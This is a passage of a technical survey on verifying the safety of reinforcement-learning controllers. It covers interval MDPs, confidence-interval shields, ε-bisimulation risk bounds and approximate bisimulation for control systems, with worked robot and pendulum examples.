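This approach doesn't carry over directly to a policy that picks actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state. The policy may choose "left" with probability 0.61 in one state and 0.62 in its neighbour, so splitting a box rarely produces pieces within which the policy behaves identically. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses interval MDPs. For each region, an optimiser bounds the network's output for every action, and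 the method converts these bounds into bounds on the action probabilities. If the probability bounds for any action are further apart than a threshold φ, the method splits the region. It uses 1,000 sampled states to choose the cut, aiming to separate states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

Their results for a cruise-control system show how much the bound depends on these choices. The controlled car must not overtake the car ahead within seven steps:

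| Shape of regions | Threshold φ | Reuses earlier regions | Upper bound on risk | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Box | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 min |
| Box | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Box | 0.33 | no | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |

"Reuses earlier regions" means that when a new region lies inside one already analysed, the program uses the larger region instead. This saves time but loosens the bound. Every row gives a valid upper bound on the risk for the same task, so the true risk is at most 0.031, and the bound in the first row is at least 20 times too high. With λ = 0.05, the controller would pass only under the bounds in the last two rows.

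For a bouncing ball, Bacci and Parker proved a risk of 0 over 20 steps from a small range of starting speeds. For a pendulum, they proved a bound of 0.057 over six steps. These horizons were typically the longest they could check within three hours. The guarantees are strong, but they cover a short time and require an exact model of the environment.

### Confidence intervals from samples

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can still use statistics to put limits on the probabilities. The robot at the ledge, for example, visited the edge ten times and fell once. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every probability of falling that is reasonably compatible with this result. At its upper limit, the chance of one fall or fewer in ten visits is 2.5%, and at its lower limit, the chance of one fall or more is 2.5%. This gives a 95% interval from 0.0025 to 0.445. With 10 falls in 100 visits,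 the interval would run from 0.049 to 0.176.

In general, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the limits for n transitions in N samples as

lower = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; n, N − n + 1)

upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; n + 1, N − n)

where Beta⁻¹ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative distribution function and τ is the permitted probability of error. The lower limit is 0 if n = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if n = N.

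In the other nine outcomes at the ledge, the robot returned to the start five times, which gives an interval from 0.187 to 0.813, and reached the goal four times, which gives 0.122 to 0.738. If the probabilities at the start are known, the worst case sends the robot from the edge into the pit with probability 0.445, back to the start with 0.433 and to the goal with 0.122. The risk from the start is then 0.215 for the fast policy and 0.047 for the slow one. With λ = 0.05, the whole MDP wrongly passes under the point estimates. Under the intervals, the fast policy correctly fails and the slow one passes.

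Each of these intervals holds with 95% confidence, but all three must hold at once for the risk bound, and the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 15%. Being 95% confident in all three requires dividing the permitted error for each by three. The slow policy's bound then rises to about 0.054, and ten visits are no longer enough to certify the policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same correction for every transition in the model. With S states and A actions there are up to S² · A transitions, so a finer partition needs higher confidence, and therefore a wider interval, for each one.

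Transitions that the agent has never observed are another difficulty, because no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The upper limit on its probability always stays above 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the list of possible transitions is known or that every possible transition has at least some probability p_min. In the second case, once the lower limits of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other transition would have a probability below p_min, so it is ruled out. If p_min is 0.01 and every sample leads to the same next state, ruling out other transitions takes 368 samples at 95% confidence for that one interval. The p_min assumption is hard to check, and it excludes failures with a probability below p_min.

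Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built on point estimates with shields built on intervals. They used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, and took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The intervals had a joint confidence of 95%. In the standard Pacman game, the agent had to avoid the ghost with probability at least 0.95.

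With small and moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level. The interval-based shields met it, but they earned lower rewards when samples were few because they blocked actions that were in fact safe enough. In some cases, such as a Pacman game with slippery movement, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. With more samples, the intervals narrowed and the reward approached that of a shield built on the true probabilities.

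Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, and a policy that is safe in 95% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a failure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that point estimates fail than that the intervals work. The proof is better evidence for the intervals, and it applies whenever they contain the true probabilities of a valid abstraction.

### Adding the variation inside a box

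Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider an abstraction valid only if the grouping is an exact bisimulation. Their Pacman abstraction qualifies because it leaves out only the coins, which affect the score but not the ghost. Boxes in a continuous space usually don't meet this requirement.

A sampling interval covers the estimation error but not the variation inside the box. Suppose the robot on the line takes 10,000 samples spread evenly over the box from 7 to 8 and enters danger 1,250 times. The 95% interval runs from 0.119 to 0.132. It is a good interval for the average of 0.125, but only about 1% of the positions in the box have a danger within it. At 7.9 the danger is 0.4, three times the upper limit. Taking more samples shrinks the interval around the average, which excludes even more positions.

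*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) has the same limitation. Its algorithm sorts data on a system's true and estimated states into bins and computes Clopper–Pearson intervals from the counts. The intervals therefore describe the mix of states in the data set and may not hold for every state in a bin.

Covering the variation as well requires knowing how quickly the dynamics can change between states. Nazeri and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two states are a distance r apart and the same action and random disturbance apply to both, the next states are at most L · r apart. One observed transition then gives information about every state in the box.

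Suppose the robot takes all its samples from the middle of the box, at 7.5. Every other position in the box is at most 0.5 away. Because L is 1 on the line, a robot starting at any of these positions with the same random error would land within 0.5 of the observed landing point. The program draws a range extending 0.5 to each side of every landing point and counts how many ranges touch the unsafe region. About half of them do, and with 10,000 samples, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit calculated from this count is about 0.51. For the lower limit, the program counts the ranges that lie entirely in the unsafe region. There are none, so the lower limit is 0. The interval from 0 to 0.51 covers the true danger at every position in the box, which runs from 0 to 0.5.

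The result depends heavily on L. If the engineer only knows that L is at most 2, the ranges double, all of them touch the unsafe region, and the upper limit becomes 1. Nazeri and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing each box into smaller cells for the calculation, without adding states to the model. With four cells and L = 2, the upper limit would approach 0.625 as the number of samples grows. If the assumed L is too small, the intervals can be too narrow and the guarantee fails. Some systems have no finite L. For example, two balls at almost the same height may hit the floor at slightly different times, one just before a time step ends and the other just after, so their velocities point in opposite directions at the end of the step.

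If L is valid, the worst case of the interval MDP gives a guarantee for the real system, at a confidence level the user chooses. The guarantee covers requirements with or without a step limit, and both the dynamics and the disturbance distribution can be unknown.

One weakness is that many lower limits stay at 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two constructions from data. If the dynamics are linear and known, and only the distribution of the disturbances is unknown, enough samples move the limits of the intervals away from 0. If the dynamics are unknown and the program relies on a Lipschitz constant, the enlarged ranges can include transitions that never appear in the data, and their lower limit remains 0. The model then does not establish whether such a transition exists. This matters most for requirements without a step limit, where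 a single extra transition can determine whether the system may stay in a loop forever.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into a software tool that needs a Lipschitz constant and a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state. The tool also offers a tighter model, the two-layer interval MDP, which limits the total probability of moving into a group of boxes. Suppose a box lies between two pits. Near its left side, the robot falls into the left pit with probability 0.3 and never into the right one. Near its right side, these probabilities are swapped. An ordinary interval MDP gives each pit a range from 0 to 0.3, so its worst case is a total risk of 0.6. If no position in the box has a total risk above 0.3, the two-layer model can rule out this false worst case by limiting the combined probability of the two pits to 0.3.

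### Samples that depend on one another

The Clopper–Pearson formula also assumes that the samples are independent. This is reasonable if a simulator can start each sample afresh. An agent that collects its data while moving through the boxes may violate the assumption, as Starre and colleagues show in an example with four concrete states.

States 1 and 2 form the abstract state A, state 3 is B and state 4 is C. From state 1, the agent moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2, it moves to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always leads back to state 1, and C always leads back to state 2.

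Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and records where it goes each time it leaves A. The first record is B with probability 0.6, and the second is B with probability 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52. Both are B with probability 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, whereas independent records would give 0.6 · 0.52 = 0.312. The records are dependent because the first helps predict where in A the agent will be next time. A first move to B brings the agent back to state 1, where B is again the more likely outcome.

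The effect would be much stronger if state 1 always led to B and state 2 always led to C. An agent that started in state 1 would record B forever, so a thousand records would contain no more information than one, yet the formula would produce a very narrow interval around a probability of 1.

Starre and colleagues repair the statistics with a result about martingales, which allows a limited kind of dependence. They compare each record with its expected value given the concrete state that the agent was actually in. Whatever happened earlier, the difference is zero on average, and this is enough to bound the sum of the differences. For a fixed number N of visits to a box with a given action, the total error of the estimated probabilities exceeds ε with probability at most

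2ᵏ · e^(−Nε²/8)

where k is the number of abstract states. The corresponding bound for independent samples has Nε²/2 in the exponent, so dependence makes the required number of visits about four times as large. With 50 abstract states, a total error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bounds ask for about 30,000 visits instead of 7,500, for each box and action.

This bound limits the estimate's distance from the visit-weighted average. In the extreme example, all the visits were to state 1, so the agent's estimate that A always leads to B is exactly right by this measure, even though it is completely wrong for state 2. Starre and colleagues therefore also assume that the states in each group have similar transition probabilities, and their performance guarantee weakens as the permitted difference grows.

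## States that behave alike within a probability tolerance

The guarantee by Starre and colleagues depends on how similar the states in a group are, so similarity needs an exact definition. The standard one is ε-bisimulation, which Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced in 2008. It is easiest to understand for a Markov chain, where the policy is fixed. P(s, A) is the probability of moving from state s into the set of states A in one step.

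Spork and colleagues state the definition in terms of a relation R, which is a list of pairs of states. The list pairs every state with itself, and if it pairs s with t, it also pairs t with s. R is an ε-bisimulation if any s and t that it pairs meet two conditions:

- s and t have the same label;
- for every set A of states, P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε.

R(A) contains every state that R pairs with some member of A. Two states s and t are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation pairs them. This means that wherever a robot in s may go next, a robot in t goes to the same place or a similar one almost as often. At ε = 0, the definition reduces to exact bisimulation.

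Suppose a robot can be in four safe states, s, t, u and v, before it ends up at the goal or in the pit:

| State | To u | To v | To goal | To pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Let R pair s with t and u with v. At ε = 0.02, the states u and v pass because their probabilities of reaching the goal and the pit differ by exactly 0.02. For s and t, take the set A that contains only u. The robot moves from s to u with probability 0.5. R(A) also contains v, which the robot reaches from t with probability 0.48, so A passes because 0.5 ≤ 0.48 + 0.02. Comparing the probabilities of reaching u alone would give a difference of 0.5, because the robot never moves from t to u. The remaining sets also pass, so s and t are 0.02-bisimilar, with risks of 0.05 and 0.0576.

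The condition covers every set A because small differences can add up. Suppose a robot in s moves to one of 100 dangerous boxes, each with probability 0.01, and a robot in t moves to one of 100 harmless boxes, each with probability 0.01. The probabilities of reaching any single box from s and t differ by only 0.01, but the probability of reaching the set of all dangerous boxes is 1 from s and 0 from t.

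*Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (Kiefer and Tang, 2021) uses an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. One robot starts in s and another in t, and they move at the same time. Each follows its own transition probabilities, but we may choose how to link their random moves. The condition holds if some way of linking them puts the robots into paired states with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example, the robots can land in u and v with probability 0.48 and both reach the goal with probability 0.5. With the remaining probability of 0.02, they end in unpaired states, one in u and the other at the goal.

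This view also makes the condition practical to check. A model with 50 states has more than 10¹⁵ sets A to test, but *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua, 2011) replaces all these tests with one maximum-flow calculation. The calculation finds how much probability can flow from the successors of s to the successors of t through links between paired states, and the condition holds if that amount is at least 1 − ε. To find all ε-bisimilar states, an algorithm starts by pairing all states with the same label, deletes the pairs that fail, and repeats until none fail. According to Kiefer and Tang, the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of states, which is too slow for large models.

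### Similar neighbours, opposite ends

Suppose eleven boxes, c₀ to c₁₀, are in a row. From box cᵢ, the robot falls into the pit with probability i/10 and otherwise reaches the goal. Neighbouring boxes differ by 0.1 in this probability, so they are alike at ε = 0.1. But c₀ and c₁₀ are not alike, because the robot never falls from c₀ and always falls from c₁₀. ε-bisimilarity is therefore not transitive, since s can be like t, and t like u, without s being like u.

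*ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais, 2025) recalls that if s and t are alike within ε₁, and t and u within ε₂, then s and u are alike within ε₁ + ε₂. A chain of ten such links, each with tolerance 0.1, guarantees only a tolerance of 1, which any two states with the same label satisfy. Because tolerances add, the smallest tolerance at which two states are alike behaves like a distance. It is one of several bisimulation metrics.

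Continuous environments contain many such chains because risk usually changes gradually. On the strip of floor where the chance of falling declines from 0.35 to 0.05, every position is like its neighbours at any tolerance above zero if the boxes are narrow enough. A merging algorithm has to cut the strip somewhere, and ε-bisimilarity doesn't determine where. If t is like both s and u, but s and u are not alike, the algorithm can merge t with either of them but not with both. Kiefer and Tang prove that choosing the cuts that give the smallest model is computationally hard.

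### Weaker and stricter tests

D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen proposed a weaker variant in 2012. It requires P(s, A) and P(t, A) to differ by at most ε only when the set A is closed under R, meaning that A contains every state that R pairs with one of its members.

Spork and colleagues show that this variant can relate states that behave in completely different ways. For example, suppose we add to the row of boxes a state s from which the robot always moves to c₀, and a state t from which it always moves to c₁₀. Let R pair s with t and each box with its neighbours. A closed set that contains one of the boxes must contain its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, so it contains all eleven. The robot enters this set with probability 1 from both s and t, so the variant treats them as alike at ε = 0.1. Two steps later, the robot that started in s is at the goal and the one that started in t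 is in the pit. The boxes c₁ to c₉ cause the mistake by linking c₀ to c₁₀ in R, although neither robot ever enters them.

The original definition avoids this mistake. If A contains only c₀, then R(A) contains c₀ and c₁. A robot in t never moves to either, so s and t fail the test at any ε below 1.

The anomaly also disappears if R sorts the states into separate groups. The closed sets are then the groups and their unions. Spork and colleagues prove that the variant agrees with the original definition in this case. An algorithm that has already chosen its groups can therefore restrict its tests to unions of groups.

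Testing the groups one at a time would not be enough, for the same reason that testing single boxes was not enough above, and in a continuous space it fails even for exact bisimulation. *Distribution-based Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (Yang, Jansen and Zhang, 2017) gives an example whose states are the numbers from 0 to 1. From both 0 and 1, the system continues with probability 1/2. If it continues from 0, its next state is uniformly distributed over the interval, while from 1 the next state tends to be higher. Every number strictly between 0 and 1 forms its own group and has probability zero of being hit, so testing one group at a time finds no difference between 0 and 1. But among these numbers, the system is more likely to continue from higher ones, so the probability that it is still running after two steps is 1/4 if it started at 0 and 7/24 if it started at 1.

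Continuous spaces cause a second difficulty because R(A) may not have a well-defined probability even if A does. Desharnais therefore restricts the 2025 results to discrete distributions. A finite model of boxes has discrete distributions, but the original environment usually doesn't.

Another variant limits the number of steps. Two states are alike for zero steps if they have the same label. They are alike for k + 1 steps if they also meet the probability condition, with R(A) replaced by the states that are like some member of A for k steps. In a corridor where the robot moves one box closer to a pit at every step, full ε-bisimulation separates all the boxes at any ε below 1, because each is a different number of steps from the pit. Over ten steps, all boxes more than ten steps from the pit are alike. This variant can therefore give a much smaller model for a requirement with a step limit.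 According to Spork and colleagues, two states are ε-bisimilar if and only if they are alike for every number of steps.

In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) instead allow no error and look for states that remain exactly bisimilar however the transition probabilities change, as long as no new transitions appear. They prove that states which stay bisimilar under all sufficiently small changes also stay bisimilar under large ones. A fast algorithm can find these states from the list of possible transitions alone, and it was useful for shrinking models in experiments.

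However, two different states qualify only if they have the same label and every possible successor of one is equivalent to every possible successor of the other. The approach therefore never merges two boxes that can each lead directly to both the pit and the goal, because the pit and the goal have different labels. It can still simplify parts of a model where chance doesn't affect safety.

### Risk within a limited number of steps

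If s and t are ε-bisimilar, their risks over k steps differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Bian and Abate (2017) proved this bound in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. It holds for any event that depends only on the labels seen in the first k steps.

This is because the two linked robots start in paired states, and at each step, if they are still paired, they remain so with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore stay paired for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. While they are paired, their labels match, and if one enters the pit, so does the other. Their outcomes can differ only if they stop being paired. This argument covers only k steps, so it also applies to states that are alike for k steps.

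| Tolerance ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

With ε = 0.01, which Ji and Filieri use in three of their environments, the bound is useful for only a few steps. If the risk limit is λ = 0.05 and the small model has a risk of 0, the original state is guaranteed to stay within the limit for five steps, where the bound is 0.049, but not for six, where it is 0.059. Keeping the difference in risk to 0.01 over 100 steps requires a tolerance of about 0.0001. Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a standard error that small requires about nine million independent visits, compared with 900 for a standard error of 0.01.

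The bound also applies to sampling error. Kiefer and Tang show that if each state's transition probabilities change by a total of at most ε, the old and new chains are ε/2-bisimilar. The martingale bound in the previous section required about 30,000 visits to each box-action pair for a total error of 0.1. With that error, the estimated chain would be only 0.05-bisimilar to the true one, even if all the states in each box behaved identically. Over ten steps, the estimated and true risks could differ by up to 0.40.

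No better bound is possible without further assumptions. Suppose one robot stands on firm ground forever, while another stands on loose ground and falls with probability ε at each step. The two positions are ε-bisimilar, and the robots' risks of falling within k steps are 0 and 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The example reaches the bound because each step adds to the same robot's risk and no later step offsets it. In many models, the true difference in risk is much smaller than the bound. For the states s and t in the first table, the bound over two steps is 0.04, but the risks differ by only 0.0076.

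### Risk without a time limit

Over an unlimited time, the robot on loose ground is certain to fall, however small ε is, while the robot on firm ground never falls. Spork and colleagues give a counterexample with three states that are ε-bisimilar to one another, although their probabilities of ever reaching the target are 0, 1/2 and 1. The robot example reproduces these values if we add a third position, from which the robot moves to firm or loose ground with probability 1/2 each. All three positions are safe, and the probability of falling in the next step is at most ε from each, so they are ε-bisimilar. In general, then, ε-bisimilar states can differ greatly in their risk of ever reaching danger.

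The problem comes from treating a state that can lead to danger as similar to one that can't. Giving all the states that can't lead to danger a shared label, such as "safe forever", prevents this. In the counterexample, firm ground gets the new label, so it no longer counts as similar to loose ground. The starting position no longer does either, because it leads to firm ground half the time.

With these labels, Spork and colleagues prove that the risks of two ε-bisimilar states differ by at most

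ε · E(N)

where N is the number of steps until the outcome is decided, meaning that the robot has reached either an unsafe state or one that is safe forever. E(N) is the expected value of N. They credit Haesaert and Soudjani with a more general version of the result.

This bound also follows from the example of the linked robots. While they are in paired states, their labels match, so the outcome is either decided for both or undecided for both. Only the steps before the decision matter, and each separates the robots with probability at most ε. Summing these probabilities gives the bound of ε times the expected number of such steps. Because the relation is symmetric, E(N) can be computed from either state, which helps if one of them belongs to a small model.

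For the robot at the ledge in the first section, E(N) from the start is about 1.16 if it always drives slowly and 1.75 if it always drives fast. The goal counts as safe forever. Under the slow policy, any state 0.01-bisimilar to the start has a risk of at most 0.021 + 0.012 = 0.033 for any number of steps, which is still within the limit λ = 0.05.

This bound is also tight. Suppose that at each step a robot stays where it is with probability 0.9, reaches the pit with probability 0.05 and reaches the goal with probability 0.05. Its run lasts ten steps on average, and its risk of ending in the pit is 0.5. A second robot also stays where it is with probability 0.9, but reaches the pit with probability 0.04 and the goal with probability 0.06, so its risk is 0.4. The two robots are 0.01-bisimilar, and their risks differ by 0.1, which is exactly the average run length times the tolerance.

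The bound is therefore more useful for tasks that end soon than for tasks that go on indefinitely. A robot that patrols a building and falls with probability 10⁻⁶ per step runs for a million steps on average. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 10,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would require ε = 10⁻⁸. Setting a step limit makes more sense for such a robot.

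Samples alone can't justify the label "safe forever", because a transition that was never sampled may still be possible. If the goal ends the run, its label is certain. For other states, the label requires known dynamics or one of the previous section's assumptions about unobserved transitions.

Long stays in one place can make the bound needlessly loose. Suppose one robot leaves its box with probability 0.1 per step and another with probability 0.2, and each is equally likely to go to the pit or the goal when it leaves. They have the same risk, 0.5, but they are alike only at ε = 0.1 or more. Their runs last ten and five steps on average, so even the better bound allows a difference of 0.5. Spork and colleagues define another variant, branching ε-bisimulation, that ignores how long a robot stays in its group and compares only where it goes when it leaves. Under this variant, the two robots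 are alike at ε = 0, and E(N) in the bound counts moves between groups instead of steps. The variant isn't suitable for requirements with a step limit, because the length of a stay affects whether they are met.

In *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, Spork, Baier and colleagues (2025) use separate tolerances for where a system goes next and how long it stays in a state. Their models describe systems in which events, such as component failures, happen at random times. One tolerance limits the difference in transition probabilities, and the other limits the ratio between the rates at which the system leaves two states. An older notion puts a single tolerance on the product of leaving rate and transition probability. In one example, it treats a change from 1/2 to 11/21 in one transition probability as equal to a change from 1/2 to 1/21 in another. The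 paper uses the separate tolerances to bound the difference in the probability of reaching a target before a deadline. These results, too, are for systems without a choice of action.

### From a fixed policy to the worst policy

The bounds so far are for a fixed policy. A bound on the maximum risk over all policies requires states to be alike under every action. Desharnais's version of the definition therefore requires the probability condition to hold for each action separately. Tracol and colleagues also cover models in which the same action can follow one of several distributions. In these models, each distribution available in s must have a counterpart in t under the same action.

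Over k steps, the maximum risks from s and t still differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Suppose one robot starts in s and follows the riskiest policy, while a second starts in t and copies the first robot's actions as long as the two are in paired states. They separate within k steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the second robot's risk is lower by at most this amount. The maximum risk from t is at least as high as the second robot's risk, and the same argument works with s and t exchanged.

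A sound verdict needs only one direction of this argument. If t belongs to the small model, it is enough that t can imitate s, because any extra dangerous behaviour in the small model can only cause false alarms. Tracol and colleagues call this one-way relation ε-simulation. Even when it holds in both directions, it is weaker than ε-bisimulation. In one of their examples, two states can each imitate the other within 1/8 but are not 1/8-bisimilar.

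The bound compares maximum risks and doesn't hold for every individual policy. Suppose the room with the ledge has a second starting position, with the same actions and transition probabilities as the first. The two positions are exactly bisimilar, but a policy that drives slowly from the first and fast from the second gives them risks of 0.021 and 0.084. A policy found on the small model therefore has to be translated so that the agent imitates it in the original environment. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) takes this approach. The paper notes that the best strategy generally can't be computed exactly for continuous models, so it relies on an approximate simulation relation between the model and a simpler one.

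Without a step limit, E(N) also depends on the policy, and a sound bound must use its largest value over all policies. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, avoid calculating E(N) separately by building the tolerance into dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. They prove that their procedure converges to a valid lower bound on the probability of meeting a requirement, and a mirrored version gives an upper bound. The results cover requirements that can be decided from a finite part of a run, such as reaching a particular state.

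Applied to risk, the idea amounts to adding ε in every round for each state s whose outcome is undecided:

x(s) = min(1, max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) + ε)

For the robot at the ledge with ε = 0.01, the equations give 0.033 for the slow policy, as before. For the maximum over both policies, they give 0.1175, while the maximum risk in the model itself is 0.1.

If the robot can also wait at the start, the maximum risk in the small model remains 0.1, because waiting is harmless there. But the equation for the start now includes the option x + ε, which raises the value in every round until it reaches 1. This bound of 1 can't be improved. In a state that is 0.01-bisimilar to the start, each moment of waiting may carry a 1% chance of falling, so a robot that waited forever would be certain to fall.

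## Models that stay within a fixed distance of the real system

A tolerance on probabilities gives weak guarantees for long runs, because a small chance of separating at each step grows into a large chance over many steps. Control theory has another notion of approximate bisimulation, which tolerates a difference in position instead of probability. The real system and its model may be in different places, but never more than a fixed distance r apart, however long the run.

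Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed this notion because they considered exact matching too restrictive for systems that interact with the physical world. Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, applies it to safety. His systems have no probabilities, only a set of possible next states for each state and action. A relation pairs states q of the real system with states z of the model, and it is an approximate bisimulation with precision r if every pair meets three conditions:

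- the outputs of q and z, such as their positions, are at most r apart;
- for every state that an action can lead to from q, the same action can lead from z to a state paired with it;
- the same holds with q and z exchanged.

Every state of either system must also belong to some pair. Many papers write ε both for the distance r and for the tolerance on probabilities, but the two measure different things. Suppose two robots always move in parallel, 2 mm apart, and one is just inside a forbidden zone while the other is just outside. They meet the distance condition at r = 2 mm, but they are not ε-bisimilar at any ε, because their labels differ. If two robots instead behave identically, except that one has a wheel that slips once in a thousand steps and sends it metres off course, they are ε-bisimilar at ε = 0.001. They don't meet the distance condition at any small r, because it covers every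 possible next state, however unlikely.

### Why the error can stay bounded

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and x is its distance in metres to the right of the middle. At each step it moves to

x′ = 0.5x + u

where u is the steering action. The model divides the width of the corridor into boxes 0.1 m wide and keeps only the centre z of the current box. It computes 0.5z + u and rounds the result to the centre of the box that contains it.

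If the robot is at 0.38 and the model at 0.35, the action u = 0.41 takes the robot to 0.60. The model computes 0.585 and rounds it to 0.55. The gap grows from 0.03 to 0.05, which is half the old gap (0.015) plus the new rounding error (0.035).

At each step, the old gap halves and rounding adds at most 0.05. A gap that starts at 0.05 is therefore at most 0.075 after one step, 0.0875 after two and 0.094 after three. It never exceeds 0.1, because a gap of 0.1 would halve to 0.05 and rounding would add at most 0.05. So pairing every x with every z at most 0.1 away gives an approximate bisimulation with r = 0.1.

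In general, if one step multiplies the gap by at most L and the boxes have width w, the limit is

r = (w/2) / (1 − L)

The distance r depends strongly on L. With L = 0.99 and the same boxes, r would be 5 m. Reducing it to 0.1 m again would require boxes 2 mm wide, which means 50 times as many boxes in one dimension and about six million times as many in four.

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, prove a more general version for systems that move in continuous time. The controller makes a decision every τ seconds, and the model is valid if

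β(r, τ) + μ + w/2 ≤ r

Here β(r, τ) limits how far apart two copies of the system can be after τ seconds if they start r apart and receive the same input, and μ is the error from rounding the inputs. In the corridor, β is 0.5r and μ is 0, so r = 0.1 just satisfies the condition.

Their example is a hanging pendulum with friction, for which β(r, τ) = 6.17 · e^(−2.08τ) · r. With a decision every 2 seconds, a grid of 25 points keeps the model's angle and angular velocity within 0.25 of the real values. The torque needs a much finer grid of about 20,000 values, because its rounding error enters the condition through a square root. Deciding more often would make the model worse, and at intervals below about 0.87 seconds, β exceeds r and no grid meets the condition. But the guarantee covers only the moments of decision, so a longer interval leaves more time in which the pendulum could enter an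 unsafe state unnoticed.

### Checking a smaller safe region

The robot and the model can be on different sides of a safety boundary, so checking the model against the original boundary doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe. Girard therefore shrinks the safe region by r on every side. If the corridor is safe from −1 to 1 and r = 0.1, the model must stay between −0.9 and 0.9. This excludes the box with centre 0.95, because the robot could be as far out as 1.05 when the model is there.

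One way to turn the model's controller into one for the robot is to run the model alongside the robot and copy the model's actions. Girard points out that this requires memory and that, if the model is deterministic, the controller ignores the robot's actual position and so cannot react to an unforeseen disturbance. His own rule uses only the robot's current position. It permits an action if the model's controller permits it in at least one state paired with that position. After such an action, the robot's new position is also paired with a state from which the model can continue safely, so the robot always has a safe action.

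Shrinking the region makes the controller more cautious than necessary, but Girard proves a limit on how much. If the model's controller is as permissive as possible, the robot's controller permits at least every action that would be allowed if only −0.8 to 0.8 were safe. We can also use the model to show that a task is impossible. If the model cannot stay between −1.1 and 1.1 from any state paired with the robot's position, then the robot cannot stay between −1 and 1 from that position.

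Narrow regions lose the largest share of their area. At r = 0.1 m, a safe strip 0.3 m wide shrinks to 0.1 m, and a strip 0.2 m wide practically disappears. In Girard's example, a voltage converter's two state variables must stay in a square with sides of 0.5. With r = 0.05, the square loses 36% of its area. The shrunken square still contains 169,744 abstract states, or 412 per side, so the grid spacing is about r/50. By the simple formula above, this corresponds to a factor L of about 0.99. Using a fine grid only where it is needed could reduce the number of states, and *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) studies models with several resolutions.

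### Systems whose errors do not shrink

If L is 1, the existing gap no longer shrinks, and rounding can add 0.05 m at every step. The formula then allows the model to be more than a metre off after 20 steps. The actual error may be smaller, since a robot that only moves by whole box widths causes no new rounding error.

With L = 2, the gap can grow from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.35, 0.75 and 1.55 m in four steps. A finer grid only delays this growth. Pola and colleagues describe an unstable system with no control input for which no model with countably many states works at any r. The real system has uncountably many states, so at least two must be paired with the same model state. These two move apart exponentially, and once they are more than 2r apart, no single model state can be within r of both.

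A control input can correct the gap. Suppose the corridor robot follows x′ = 2x + u, and the controller adds −1.5 · (x − z) to the model's action. The gap before rounding is then 2(x − z) − 1.5(x − z) = 0.5(x − z), and r is 0.1 again. The correction uses up to 0.15 of the steering range, which the model's controller must leave free. The guarantee applies only to controllers that make this correction.

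The usual alternative does not require a single model state to track the robot. In the grids that Brorholt and colleagues use for shields, a box has a transition to every box that any of its states can reach. This is a one-sided simulation, in which only the model has to match the real system's transitions, and it needs no limit on L. Under x′ = 2x + u, the action u = −1.5 moves every position between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.3 and 0.5, so it is safe throughout that box.

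Errors don't accumulate here because the controller checks which box the robot is in before every action. If it had to plan several actions without checking, it would have to follow the model's transitions from box to box. Those transitions include every position in each box they reach, so they can lead to 3 boxes after one step, 7 after two and 31 after four. There are actually at most 17 boxes where the robot could be after four steps.

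Pola and colleagues stress that if a one-sided model has no safe controller, the real system may still have one. The point circling an obstacle, from the section on boxes, is an example. Its L is 1 because a rotation preserves distances. An approximate bisimulation can support either conclusion, that a safe controller exists or that none does, and leaves only cases near the boundary undecided.

### Combining distance and probability

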